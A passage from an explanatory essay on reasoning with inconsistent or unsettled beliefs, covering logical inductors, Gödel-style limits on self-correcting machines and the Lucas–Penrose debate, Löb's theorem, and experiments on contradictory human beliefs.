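Logical inductors do better because they learn patterns. Suppose a program can quickly write down a series of theorems whose proofs take longer and longer to find. The n-th theorem might have no published proof until long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the agent's price for the n-th theorem on day n still approaches one dollar. They compare the agent to G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas before he could verify them. The agent also learns to use frequencies when it can find no better pattern. If no efficient method predicts distant digits of π, the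 agent's price for "the n-th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

### What holds on a particular day

All of these guarantees allow exceptions at the beginning. The agent may misprice the n-th theorem by more than a cent on only finitely many days, but that could still mean a trillion days. If we replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, such as one cent for "1 + 1 = 2", traders could gain only a finite amount in that time, so the altered agent would still meet the criterion. We therefore cannot use the criterion alone to fault anything an agent has done up to a given day.

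We also can't calculate how long a theorem's price will take to settle near one dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no program can produce, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of one dollar. With such deadlines, we could decide whether any statement was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the statement's price had missed a deadline. The search would eventually find a proof of any provable statement, and the price of an unprovable one would eventually miss a deadline because it settles below a dollar. No such decision method exists for arithmetic, so we again face Putnam's problem with the last answer.

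The program that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed does obey limits at finite times, because the combined traders can never gain much. The weights it gives them imply that the tenth trader on the list, with five dollars to lose, can never gain more than about 100,000 dollars. For the twentieth trader, the limit is about 100 million. These limits hold every day, but they are far too loose to help anyone decide what to believe on any given day.

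Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are not for practical use and call the running time abysmal. They suggest comparing logical inductors to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but resembles many successful methods in statistics. They leave open whether a small market of simple traders would learn logical patterns well in some limited field.

### Work since 2016

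Later work has mostly clarified the theory's limits or extended it to new problems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task. This is a large gap in a theory of reasoners with limited computation.

Logical induction also gives no way to choose what to do, or even which statement to think about next, because it only assigns probabilities. Oesterheld and Demski (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces one decision after another, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents. Each hypothesis recommends actions and predicts how much reward they will bring. The agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those that deliver the reward they predict.

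*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a better theory could make an agent's probabilities coherent from the start. Putnam had also hoped for a system of probabilities that covered a language rich enough for science and that a machine could use. The paper examines a well-known framework that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, and shows that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. It then weakens the framework to depend on what is provable instead of what is true. The most natural version can be defined in arithmetic, but it is still not computable. If an agent has to reason about arithmetic and run on a computer, coherence in the limit may be close to the best it can have.

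Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using logical induction in games between computer programs that can read each other's code. Some of these programs cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will cooperate too. A program that meets an unfamiliar opponent may find no proof either way within its time limit. With logical induction, it could assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and adjust that probability as it keeps searching for a proof.

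### Acting before the beliefs have settled

Suppose an engineer has to decide this afternoon whether to cancel a program that has been running for a week. Putnam's machine prints "does not halt", as it would for any program that was still running. Its last answer will be correct, but that doesn't help her decide today. She would do better to ask how long similar programs usually take, even though that method might give wrong answers about some programs forever.

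A guarantee in the limit does rule out permanent faults. Gogoladze's agent, which might drop and restore the same belief forever, would not improve with more time, and neither would an agent that kept pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A designer choosing between two agents that perform equally well today can reasonably prefer the one that will eventually correct its mistakes. But the guarantee cannot make up for poor performance today, because nobody knows how long the corrections will take.

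How useful it is for beliefs to settle down eventually also depends on how much harm a mistake can do. An agent that makes a small bet every day, and makes only finitely many bad ones, loses a finite amount, so its average loss per day shrinks towards zero. That is some reassurance for a company that sets thousands of prices, but not for an engineer who approves one bridge. The agent in Oesterheld and Demski's theory has to test every hypothesis again and again, including the hypothesis that the bridge will hold 500 tonnes, and the agent may not survive that test.

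Some learning methods have a stronger guarantee because their number of mistakes is limited in advance. Suppose an agent has 1,000 rules for predicting whether it will rain tomorrow, and one of them is always right. Each day it follows the majority of the rules that have never failed. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules are eliminated, so it can make at most nine mistakes before only the correct rule is left. It still can't tell which mistake will be its last, but it can decide in advance whether nine would be acceptable. This limit depends on a perfect rule being on the list. A logical inductor needs no such assumption, because it eventually takes every efficient trader into account, but it also has no comparable limit on its mistakes.

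## Does a machine that corrects itself escape Gödel's theorems?

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some questions about numbers undecided and cannot prove its own consistency. His theorems concern systems that never retract a conclusion. Putnam's trial-and-error machines and Magari's dialectical systems can do so, and might therefore escape these limits. This possibility has interested philosophers mainly because some of them used Gödel's theorems to argue that no machine could be a mind.

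### The two theorems

Let S be a formal system that uses classical logic and meets two conditions:

- A computer can check whether a list of formulas is a proof in S. It can therefore also print all the theorems of S, one after another.
- S proves the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, which are a few basic facts about addition and multiplication.

The first theorem is that there is a sentence G about whole numbers such that:

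- if S is consistent, S does not prove G;
- if S is also 1-consistent, S does not prove not-G.

A consistent system is 1-consistent if, for any property a computer can check, it never proves that some number has the property while also proving of each number that it doesn't. Gödel assumed a somewhat stronger condition. In 1936 Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which plain consistency is enough to show that the system can neither prove nor refute it.

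The second theorem needs more arithmetic. Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds the principle of induction to Robinson arithmetic. If S contains PA and is consistent, then S does not prove the sentence "S is consistent". This sentence must be of the standard kind, which uses the definition of a proof in S to express that S has no proof of 0 = 1.

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, an essay first published in 1967, sketches the proofs. Gödel gave every formula and every list of formulas a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For any particular number, S can then prove whether or not it codes a proof of G. Gödel constructed G so that it means "no number codes a proof of G in S". The rest takes four steps:

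1. Suppose S proves G. Then some number codes the proof, and S can verify this, so S also proves that G has a proof. That is not-G, so S is inconsistent.
2. If S is consistent, it therefore does not prove G. But this is exactly what G means, so G is true.
3. Suppose a consistent S proves not-G. Then S proves that some number codes a proof of G. No number does, and S can rule out each one in turn, so S is not 1-consistent.
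4. PA is strong enough to carry out step 1. S therefore proves "if S is consistent, then G". If S also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G, which a consistent S cannot do.

A system can be consistent without being 1-consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so we can add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA without creating a contradiction. The enlarged system proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but it also proves, for each particular number, that the number does not code such a proof.

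### Turing on machines that make mistakes

Alan Turing discussed such limits in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He imagined an opponent objecting that a machine for deciding whether formulas are provable must sometimes fail to answer, while a mathematician would look for new methods. Turing replied that we should in fairness let the machine give an occasional wrong answer instead of none, since mathematicians also blunder when they try new methods and we give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems did not limit how much intelligence a machine could show if nobody expected it to be infallible.

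Turing replied similarly in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He argued that people often answer questions wrongly too, and that someone who finds a question a machine gets wrong has beaten only that machine, since another might answer it correctly.

We can make Turing's point more precise by distinguishing two sets of sentences for a machine that takes conclusions back: everything it ever asserts, and the assertions it never takes back, called its limiting belief set. A computer can list everything the machine ever asserts, but the list is likely to contain contradictions. The limiting belief set may be consistent, but in general no computer can list it, because there is no general way to tell which assertions are final. Gödel's theorems require a consistent set that a computer can list, so they need not apply to either.

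### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argued that Gödel's first theorem proves that minds are not machines. His argument has these steps:

1. A machine has a definite number of operations and initial assumptions, so we can write them down as a formal system. Whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of that system.
2. A machine that fully models a mind must be able to do arithmetic, since minds can.
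3. If the machine is consistent, it cannot produce its Gödel sentence G as true.
4. We can follow Gödel's proof and see that G is true.
5. We can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so it does not fully model the mind.

Adding G to the machine's axioms does not help, because the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Lucas also answered Turing's remark that we beat only one machine at a time. Anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to say which machine it is, and Lucas only needs to show that the mind differs from that machine, not that it is better.

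The logician Hartley Rogers suggested that a machine might escape Gödel's theorems by adopting an unproved statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as an axiom. If this led to a contradiction, the machine would drop the axiom and adopt its negation. Lucas replied that once a machine has definite rules for adding and dropping axioms, we can construct a Gödel sentence for it as for any other machine. But this does not follow from the results he cited, which are for axioms that a computer can list. A computer cannot generally list the axioms that a machine like Rogers's will never drop.

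Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas's argument would not apply to it. Lucas accepted that people contradict themselves, but wrote that "our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than set policies". He argued that people try to remove a contradiction when they notice it and are selective about what they assert, whereas an inconsistent machine would keep both halves of the contradiction and assert anything.

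Lucas contrasts a person who corrects errors with a machine that does not. His description of people is fairly accurate, but it also fits many machines. An agent using active logic, for example, stops relying on two beliefs when it notices that they conflict, and it doesn't go on to assert unrelated claims, such as that the Moon is hollow.

Lucas did consider machines that avoid contradictions. One might keep whichever of P and not-P has the shorter proof, or arrange its axioms in order and reject the last one that the contradiction depends on. He found this irrational, because the machine would accept an argument in one case and refuse the same kind of argument in another, only to avoid an unwelcome result. He wrote that people reject a faulty axiom altogether. His criticism is fair if the machine keeps the axiom and occasionally ignores it. But Magari's mathematician removes the axiom,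 as Lucas recommends, and applies the same rules of inference to everything that remains, which a computer could also do.

### How do we know that the machine is consistent?

Gödel's proof establishes only that G is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional too. Putnam objected in 1960 that Lucas could go further than the machine only if he knew that it was consistent, which may be very hard to find out. For example, W. V. Quine proposed the set theory New Foundations in 1937, but logicians did not establish its consistency until 2024, when a computer checked a proof by Randall Holmes. Until then, nobody could see that the theory's Gödel sentence was true, though anyone could have written it down.

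In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect first presented in 1990, Lucas (2003) answers that his argument is a debate between two people. His opponent claims that a certain machine is equivalent to a mind, and Lucas asks whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and is not a model of a mind. If it cannot, it is consistent, because an inconsistent machine could prove every sentence, and Lucas can therefore assert the Gödel sentence. Either way, he argues, the machine differs from him.

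But the opponent may be sincerely wrong about whether the machine is consistent. Gottlob Frege believed that his system of logic was consistent until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. If Frege had offered his system as a model of the mind and vouched for its consistency, Lucas would have asserted a false Gödel sentence. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, adds that no computer can list all the consistent machines and only those. Someone who could always vouch correctly would therefore have a power that no machine has, and Lucas cannot assume that people have such a power when that is what he is trying to prove.

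Krajewski also proved a general theorem against arguments of this type. Suppose that Lucas has a method for answering machines with sentences that they cannot prove. A computer must be able to follow the method, and it must work for every consistent machine, though it may give any answer or none for the others. Then the answers contradict each other:

1. Suppose that all of Lucas's answers together are consistent.
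2. A computer can follow his method, so some machine K produces exactly these answers.
3. K is consistent, so the method must answer K with a sentence that K does not produce.
4. But this sentence is one of Lucas's answers, so K does produce it, which is a contradiction.

Lucas could avoid this result by using a method that no computer could follow, but then he would again be assuming what he wanted to prove. Krajewski proved a similar theorem about the physicist Roger Penrose, who revived the argument in 1989 and later claimed only to answer sound machines. Its conclusion is that at least one of Penrose's answers is false.

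These theorems apply to every answer Lucas ever gives, so he does better if he can withdraw some. Suppose he answers every formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic with its Gödel sentence, but withdraws the answer if he later finds that the system proves it. The answers he never withdraws are all true, because a Gödel sentence is true if its system does not prove it. They include an answer to every such system that is consistent. Lucas would then succeed in the long run against all fixed formal systems, but a computer could follow the same procedure, so his contest cannot distinguish a person from a machine that corrects itself.

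Benacerraf began by assuming that everything he can prove is true, and that some machine can prove everything he can. Suppose he can also prove that this machine has enough arithmetic, and that he can prove everything it proves. Then he can prove that the machine is consistent, because all its theorems are among his own. The machine can therefore prove this too, which contradicts Gödel's second theorem. One of the assumptions must be false, but it need not be the assumption that a machine can match him, so he may be a machine without being able to find out which one.

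In *Satan stultified*, a reply from 1968, Lucas (2003) called this position empty because it does not specify what sort of machine a person is. He also called it incoherent because, for each machine, he has an argument that he is not that one. The charge of emptiness is weak. A doctor can have good evidence that one of a patient's genes causes an illness before she knows which gene it is. The charge of incoherence holds only if Lucas can recognise, for any machine he might be, that all its theorems are true. If Benacerraf is right, Lucas could not do this for the machine he actually is.

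Krajewski imagines a colony of robots on the Moon that evolves until it produces Luke, whose mathematical abilities exactly match Lucas's. Neither could prove that they were equivalent, and Luke could use Lucas's argument to conclude that he was superior to every human.

Putnam (1995) returned to the subject of errors in *Shadows of the mind*, his review of Penrose's book of the same name. Penrose had written that mathematicians make mistakes but correct them on reflection. Putnam replied that a program simulating them would then also have to revise its conclusions. Such programs exist, but "they are not of the kind to which Gödel's Theorem applies". He was right about the theorem that Gödel proved, but a similar theorem does apply to such programs.

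### Sentences that a machine never takes back

Savelyev (2020), in *Incompleteness for Stably Consistent Formal Systems*, represents a self-correcting machine as a function M. At each moment n it outputs a sentence of arithmetic, α, with a sign:

- M(n) = (α, +) means that at moment n the machine asserts α.
- M(n) = (α, −) means that at moment n it no longer asserts α.

A sentence is stable if it belongs to the machine's limiting belief set, and the machine is stably consistent if its stable sentences are consistent.

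For example, a machine might treat equations the way Putnam's machine treats programs, asserting that each one has no whole-number solution until it finds one. It would retract this claim about x³ − 2x − 21 = 0 when it tried x = 3, but it would never have to retract it about x² − 2 = 0.

Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems*, proves that both of Gödel's theorems have counterparts for these machines. Suppose that a computer can carry out M, and that all of PA follows from M's stable sentences. From the machine's program, we can then construct a sentence α such that:

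- if the stable sentences are 1-consistent, α does not follow from them, and α is true;
- if they are also 2-consistent, not-α does not follow from them either;
- if they are 1-consistent, they do not imply their own 1-consistency.

2-consistency extends 1-consistency to properties of a number m that have the form "g(m, n) holds for every n". A computer can check g for particular values of m and n, but it might never finish checking whether m has the property.

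Gödel's original proof does not work here. A formal system can verify that it has proved a sentence by checking the proof, but a self-correcting machine cannot verify that it will never take a sentence back. Savelyev solves this with a bolder machine, N, which asserts everything that M asserts and also makes guesses. For every property that a computer can check, N guesses that all numbers have it, and takes this back if it finds an exception. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

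1. If M's stable sentences are 1-consistent, N's are consistent. N's additional stable sentences are all true, so M could contradict them only by asserting that there is an exception where there is none. 1-consistency rules this out.
2. Let α mean "α does not permanently follow from what N asserts".
3. Suppose that α follows from M's stable sentences. Then it also follows from N's, and there is a moment after which N never loses it.
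4. "N never loses α after this moment" is a true statement of the kind that N guesses, so N asserts it and never takes it back. But it implies not-α, so N's stable sentences are inconsistent.
5. By step 1, M's stable sentences are then not 1-consistent.

This supplies much of what Lucas's reply to Rogers lacked. If a self-correcting machine contains PA and is 2-consistent in the limit, there is a sentence that it never settles. However, the theorem doesn't support Lucas's conclusion that people differ from such machines. To recognise that α is true, we would have to know that the machine's stable sentences are 1-consistent, and we can't find this out by watching the machine for any finite time.

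### Complete and consistent, but wrong

Savelyev's conditions are stronger than consistency, and they have to be. Suppose a machine starts with PA and goes through a list of all the sentences of arithmetic. It works like a dialectical system, except that it replaces each rejected sentence with its negation, which is close to Rogers's proposal. If PA is consistent, so is the limiting belief set. For each sentence of arithmetic, the set contains either that sentence or its negation, so it is complete, and the conclusion of Gödel's first theorem does not hold for it.

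However, some of its final answers are wrong. If the first sentence on the list is "PA is inconsistent", the machine accepts it and never encounters a contradiction, so it keeps this falsehood forever. Lucas warned in 1961 that a machine that accepts the first of two undecidable sentences might choose the negation of a Gödel sentence and become unsound without becoming inconsistent.

A better list begins with "PA is consistent". The machine keeps this sentence. PA proves that the procedure works if PA is consistent, so the machine can prove that its limiting belief set is consistent. It therefore escapes the plain form of the second theorem too.

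No ordering that a computer can produce will remove all the false answers. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. If one could, we could express the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", in arithmetic and derive a contradiction. But "the machine accepts x at some stage and does not drop it at any later stage" can be written as a formula of arithmetic, and it defines the machine's limiting belief set. That set therefore differs from the set of truths. Since it is complete, and a complete set without falsehoods would be exactly the set of truths, it must contain a falsehood.

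The table compares three machines, assuming that the axioms of PA are true. The third is Savelyev's machine N when M asserts only the theorems of PA.

| Machine | Consistent in the limit? | Complete? | Sound in the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves theorems from PA and never takes one back | Yes | No | Yes |
| Starts with PA and tries every sentence in turn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starts with PA and guesses only that all numbers have a checkable property | Yes | No | Yes |

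Savelyev reads Turing as suggesting that we can avoid Gödel's limits by giving up the hope of consistency or soundness, and he calls this untenable. People make mistakes, but he thinks human knowledge appears to converge on truth, so he finds it inconceivable that the mathematics humanity would accept in the limit is not 1-consistent. If a computer could in principle reproduce that process, there is a true sentence of arithmetic that humanity will never prove.

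His premise is less certain than he suggests. A community that adopted "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom would never encounter a contradiction, so the absence of contradictions so far does not show that our axioms are free from such errors. Mathematicians seem unlikely to adopt this axiom, but a false consequence of some attractive principle about infinite sets could be much harder to notice.

Turing and Savelyev also disagree less than it appears. The third machine in the table makes many mistakes along the way, but it ends up accepting every true statement that all numbers have some checkable property. No machine that is always right can list all of these statements, which include the Gödel sentence of every consistent formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic. So Turing was right that a machine can gain something by being fallible. Savelyev is right that temporary mistakes are not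 enough to settle every question, because a consistent machine that settles every question must also make some mistakes that it never corrects.

### Can an agent prove that its own reasoning is sound?

Benacerraf's argument relied on the principle that everything he can prove is true, and in an appendix he derived a contradiction from this principle. Let K be the sentence "I cannot prove K". By the principle, if he can prove K, then K is true, so he cannot prove it. Therefore he cannot prove K. But this is what K means, so he has just proved K.

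Martin Löb proved a theorem in 1955 about how far a formal system can vouch for itself. Let S be a formal system that contains PA:

If S proves "if S proves P, then P", then S proves P.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose S proves "if S proves P, then P", and we add not-P to S as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that S does not prove P. This amounts to proving that S is consistent with not-P, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By the second theorem, it is inconsistent. Since not-P contradicts S, S proves P.

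Suppose an engineer reasons within such a system and wants to rely on last week's proof that a bridge will hold, without rereading it. She would like to prove that whenever her system proves a bridge will hold, the bridge will hold. But if she can prove this about a particular bridge, Löb's theorem implies that she can prove the bridge will hold, even if nobody has calculated its loads. If she can prove the corresponding statement for every sentence, she can prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. She can still use last week's result or check the proof again, but if her system is consistent, she cannot prove within it that all its theorems are true.

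Lucas argued that Gödel ruled out a formal proof of a system's consistency from within the system, but not an informal argument for it from outside. He thought it reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency, because thought would be impossible without that assumption and because we can resolve to remove any inconsistency we find.

We can formalize trust in a system S by building a new system that adds to S, for every sentence P, the axiom "if S proves P, then P". If S is sound, the new system is also sound and proves that S is consistent, but it does not prove its own consistency. Proving that would require a third system, whose consistency would require a fourth to prove, and so on.

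The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that we may be able to judge PA from outside it, but it is not clear that we can judge ourselves that way, and that an assumption can be necessary for thought and still be false. A further difficulty is that a person who draws conclusions from her informal trust is using it as a premise. She then has to vouch for reasoning that includes that premise, and Löb's theorem applies to all of that reasoning if a computer could follow it.

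Lucas's resolution to remove inconsistencies is easier to defend because it is a policy rather than a claim about what is true. The engineer can rely on her conclusions and withdraw them when they conflict, without first proving that this will work. She has no guarantee that it will, but Löb's theorem shows that she could not have proved one within her own system.

If the engineer also permanently believes that all her permanent beliefs are true, she will be wrong about at least one. Let K now be the sentence "K is not one of my permanent beliefs". She reasons that if K were one of them, it would be true, and so it would not be one of them. She concludes that K is not one of her permanent beliefs, which is K itself. Benacerraf reached a contradiction here because he could see that he had proved K. The engineer may not reach one, because she cannot see that she will never give K up. But if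 she never gives it up, K is one of her permanent beliefs and is therefore false.

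## Are human beliefs inconsistent, and can inconsistent agents model them?

When Putnam suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, Lucas replied that people try to remove a contradiction once they notice it. Both claims are about human psychology, so experiments can test them. Almost everyone agrees that people's beliefs sometimes conflict, but it is hard to show that one person holds conflicting beliefs at the same time.

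### Catching someone in a contradiction

Someone can make contradictory statements without having inconsistent beliefs. Suppose she tells one friend that lichen is a moss and later tells another that it is not. She may have changed her mind after reading a book. Or she may have lied to the first friend, who has an irrational fear of fungus, to get him to go hiking, as in an example from *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* (Johnston, 2022).

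In 2025 the Princeton researchers Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, proposed three criteria for a real case:

1. One person gives conflicting answers, with no chance to learn anything in between.
2. The answers express beliefs the person actually has, and are not guesses.
3. The person acknowledges the conflict, which makes it less likely that she merely misread a question.

Earlier evidence usually fails to meet one of these conditions. People asked twice what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States give two different answers, but both are guesses. A 2012 study found that people who found it more plausible that Princess Diana was murdered also found it more plausible that she faked her death. Later work traced the correlation almost entirely to people who rejected both theories. If many people firmly reject both and the rest are less sure, the two ratings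 rise together even if nobody accepts both.

### Whales and ducks

Sommer and Lombrozo wrote sets of three questions, such as:

1. Do whales have hair?
2. Are whales mammals?
3. Do all mammals have hair?

Someone who answers "no, yes, yes" has contradicted herself. The "no" is wrong, because whales do have a little hair. In this order, the first question gives her no reason to think about mammals, but in the reverse order she has just answered the two questions that settle it. Another set had three questions: In which month does Congress certify the presidential vote? On what date in 2021 did a crowd storm the Capitol? What official event was going on there at the time?

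In the first experiment, 500 American adults each answered one of four such sets, in one order or the other. They could answer "I don't know", and the researchers never counted anyone who did so as inconsistent. In the unhelpful order, 20.5% of people contradicted themselves, compared with 8% in the helpful order. Everyone then saw their three answers together and could ask to change any of them. People with inconsistent answers were much more likely to ask for a change. About 70% of all the people who made a change picked an answer responsible for a conflict.

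Perhaps these people had consistent beliefs but understood a question differently by the end. The second experiment tested this with questions designed to cause such a shift, such as "Do all ducks lay eggs?", "Do male ducks lay eggs?" and "Are male ducks considered ducks?" Many people answer "yes, no, yes", because the first question makes them think of kinds of duck and the second of individual birds. Another 274 people answered one set of each type, always in the unhelpful order, and explained why they had changed their answers or kept them.

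| | Whale-type questions | Duck-type questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of these, blamed their own answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of these, blamed their reading of the questions | 56% | 87% |

About 22 people, or 8% of the participants, contradicted themselves on a whale-type set, wanted to change an answer, and attributed the contradiction to their answer rather than to the question. Sommer and Lombrozo call this a highly conservative estimate. Some who blamed the question may have been saving face, but others may really have taken "all mammals" to mean "mammals in general".

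The researchers chose questions that would trip people up, so the 8% doesn't measure how many of people's beliefs conflict. But each person in the second experiment saw only one whale-type set. If a random 8% of people contradicted themselves on each of 30 such sets, about 92% would do so on at least one. Nearly everyone probably has some conflicting beliefs.

The contradictions were hidden, like the one between Ana's beliefs about the library and the public holiday. Nobody had to answer both yes and no to the same question, so the experiments don't show that people hold direct contradictions. A participant may also have formed her opinion about whale hair on the spot, but that matters less, since a new belief can still conflict with another.

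### Corrections that people remember and ignore

The participants in the Princeton study repaired their beliefs fairly readily once they saw the problem. *The Fragmentation of Belief*, by Bendaña and Mandelbaum, describes experiments in which people did worse. In one, from 1994, participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth reported that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders were in the room where the fire began, and the sixth retracted this. Ten minutes later, participants answered questions about the fire. Ninety percent of those who had seen the correction still mentioned the paint or the gas. Asked about the toxic fumes, one answered "Burning paint." Yet over 90% of them also remembered the correction.

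Another group read the correction only at the end of the messages. They had far longer to draw conclusions from the first report, but they performed about the same as the group that read the correction earlier. This is some evidence that the earlier group's performance wasn't due to conclusions they had drawn from the first report and kept after losing the grounds for them, as an AGM agent with no record of its reasons may do.

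Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the participants believed both the report and the correction. This is possible, but participants could remember the correction without believing it. Some may have suspected the warehouse's owner of a cover-up. Others may have mentioned paint because the question asked for a *possible* cause and they had no better idea. Nobody showed the participants their answers side by side, so the experiment doesn't meet the third criterion.

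A Swedish experiment from 2012 tested whether people notice when an opinion they have just given is reversed. Participants agreed or disagreed with moral statements, such as the claim that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The experimenters then secretly changed "permissible" to "forbidden". Some participants failed to notice and gave reasons for the opposite of what they had just said. Bendaña and Mandelbaum again conclude that these people held both opinions. The participants may instead have had no settled opinion, or have talked themselves into a new one. In any case, people can miss a conflict with something they said minutes earlier if they can no longer see it.

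### Why nobody can check everything

In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued that even a more careful person could not avoid inconsistency by checking her beliefs, because she has too many to list.

In his later book *Minimal Rationality* (1986), he put a number on the difficulty. A truth table lists every combination of true and false for a set of statements. With n independent statements, it has 2ⁿ lines. To find out whether some beliefs about them are consistent, we can look for a line on which every belief is true. One such line is enough to prove that they are consistent, but to prove that they are not, we have to go through the whole table. Cherniak imagined a computer that could check a line in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. For 138 independent beliefs, the calculation is roughly

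2¹³⁸ × 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ s ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ s

This is about 60 billion years, more than four times the age of the universe.

The calculation rules out only one slow method. Modern programs often handle much larger problems in propositional logic because they can discard huge numbers of lines at once. But people's beliefs also include generalizations such as "all mammals have hair", and once generalizations are allowed, Church and Turing's proof rules out any algorithm that always works.

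Human memory imposes a much lower limit. Cherniak describes the standard psychological model, in which a person can hold only about six items in mind at a time, while everything else sits in long-term memory and has almost no effect on what she does. If she had just 10,000 beliefs and compared one pair every second without sleeping, she would need about a year and seven months to get through them all. She would still miss the contradiction about whales, because any two of its three beliefs are compatible. Checking every set of three, at one set per second, would take her over 5,000 years.

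A person might still be consistent by luck, but she can't make sure of it. Cherniak uses this to explain why someone with many beliefs can more reasonably admit that some of them are false than someone with two. A person who already has good reason to think her beliefs conflict somewhere loses little by adding one more conflict.

### The street and the railway

Nobody can search her whole memory, so Cherniak argues that people must sort their beliefs by subject to find the relevant ones quickly. In his example, Smith lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. Smith knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that his match has a flame. But he was looking for a source of light, so he searched his memory under "illumination", and his belief that flames ignite petrol was under "ignition". Large groups of beliefs take too long to search, but if the groups are small, the belief one needs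 is often in another group.

On a stronger version of this idea, called fragmentation, a person's beliefs form separate compartments. Each is consistent, and each guides her in its own situations. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators*, offered himself as an example. He used to have three beliefs about Princeton, where "roughly" means to within 20 degrees:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
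- The railway nearby runs roughly north–south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

East–west and north–south are 90 degrees apart. Even if the street and the railway are each off by as much as 20 degrees, towards each other, they are still 50 degrees apart. They can't be within 20 degrees of parallel, so the three beliefs are inconsistent, although any two are compatible.

Lewis explained that he had never used all three beliefs at once. One compartment contained the first and third, and another contained the second and third. He drew on one when he thought about the street and the other when he thought about the railway. No single compartment implied the conjunction of all three, so he didn't believe it. When he put the three together, he changed his mind at once and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

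These compartments resemble maximal consistent subsets, but Lewis had only two compartments and his beliefs have three such subsets. The subset without a compartment contains his beliefs about the two compass directions but not the belief that the lines are parallel. It is consistent, but apparently he was never in a situation where he needed it. Which compartments a person has depends on her habits and history.

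Lewis was inclined to think that classical logic holds without restriction inside each compartment. That can't be literally true of a person, since she would then believe every logical consequence of the beliefs in that compartment.

### Separate compartments or one store that nobody checks?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum defend fragmentation against the "web of belief", a picture they trace to W. V. Quine, in which all of a person's beliefs form one network and a change anywhere spreads until everything is consistent again. The Princeton results are strong evidence against the web, but fragmentation is not the only alternative. Sommer and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that we should expect any large store of beliefs that nobody has checked to be inconsistent. On their view, consistency needs explaining, and people achieve it only among beliefs that come to mind together.

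Most of the evidence for fragmentation fits this simpler view too. Bendaña and Mandelbaum point out that when a person guesses twice at the same question about airports, the average tends to be more accurate than either guess, especially if the guesses are three weeks apart. They think she consults a different compartment each time, but she could equally be recalling different facts from one store.

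Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite experiments on conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food, and unlearns it in a second room where no food follows the bell. Back in the first room, it salivates at the bell again. People show the same effect. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain that the second room never activated one copy of the old association, so that copy remained. But perhaps the dog learned that the bell means food in the first room but not in the second, and these beliefs don't conflict.

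The two views do differ about conflicts within a compartment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum hold that a person repairs these automatically, whereas on the single-store view they last until the person happens to think of both beliefs together. The whale questions are all on one topic, so if compartments correspond to topics, people should have repaired that contradiction long ago. A defender of compartments could answer that "whales have no hair" is stored with beliefs about the sea, and "all mammals have hair" with school biology. But if we draw a boundary wherever we find a contradiction, the boundaries don't explain why the contradictions last.

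To avoid this, an experiment would have to locate the compartments before looking for contradictions. Researchers could teach people facts about an imaginary town, some in one room and some in another, and find out which facts people reliably recall as a group. Then they could plant contradictions both within and between these groups of facts, and test people again a week later. If the contradictions within groups had disappeared without anyone mentioning both sides, that would be good evidence for compartments. If both kinds had survived equally well, a single store would be the better explanation. Different answers in different rooms would not be enough evidence for compartments, since a room can also serve as a reminder when there is only one store.

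Bendaña and Mandelbaum are less hopeful. They admit in a footnote that they have no idea how to tell a bad search from separate storage, and they treat the two as the same for their purposes. If they are the same, much of the disagreement disappears, leaving only the claim about automatic repair. One Princeton result makes that claim look doubtful, because 8% of people contradicted themselves even in the helpful order, with all three questions in a row.

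### Could we be misreading them?

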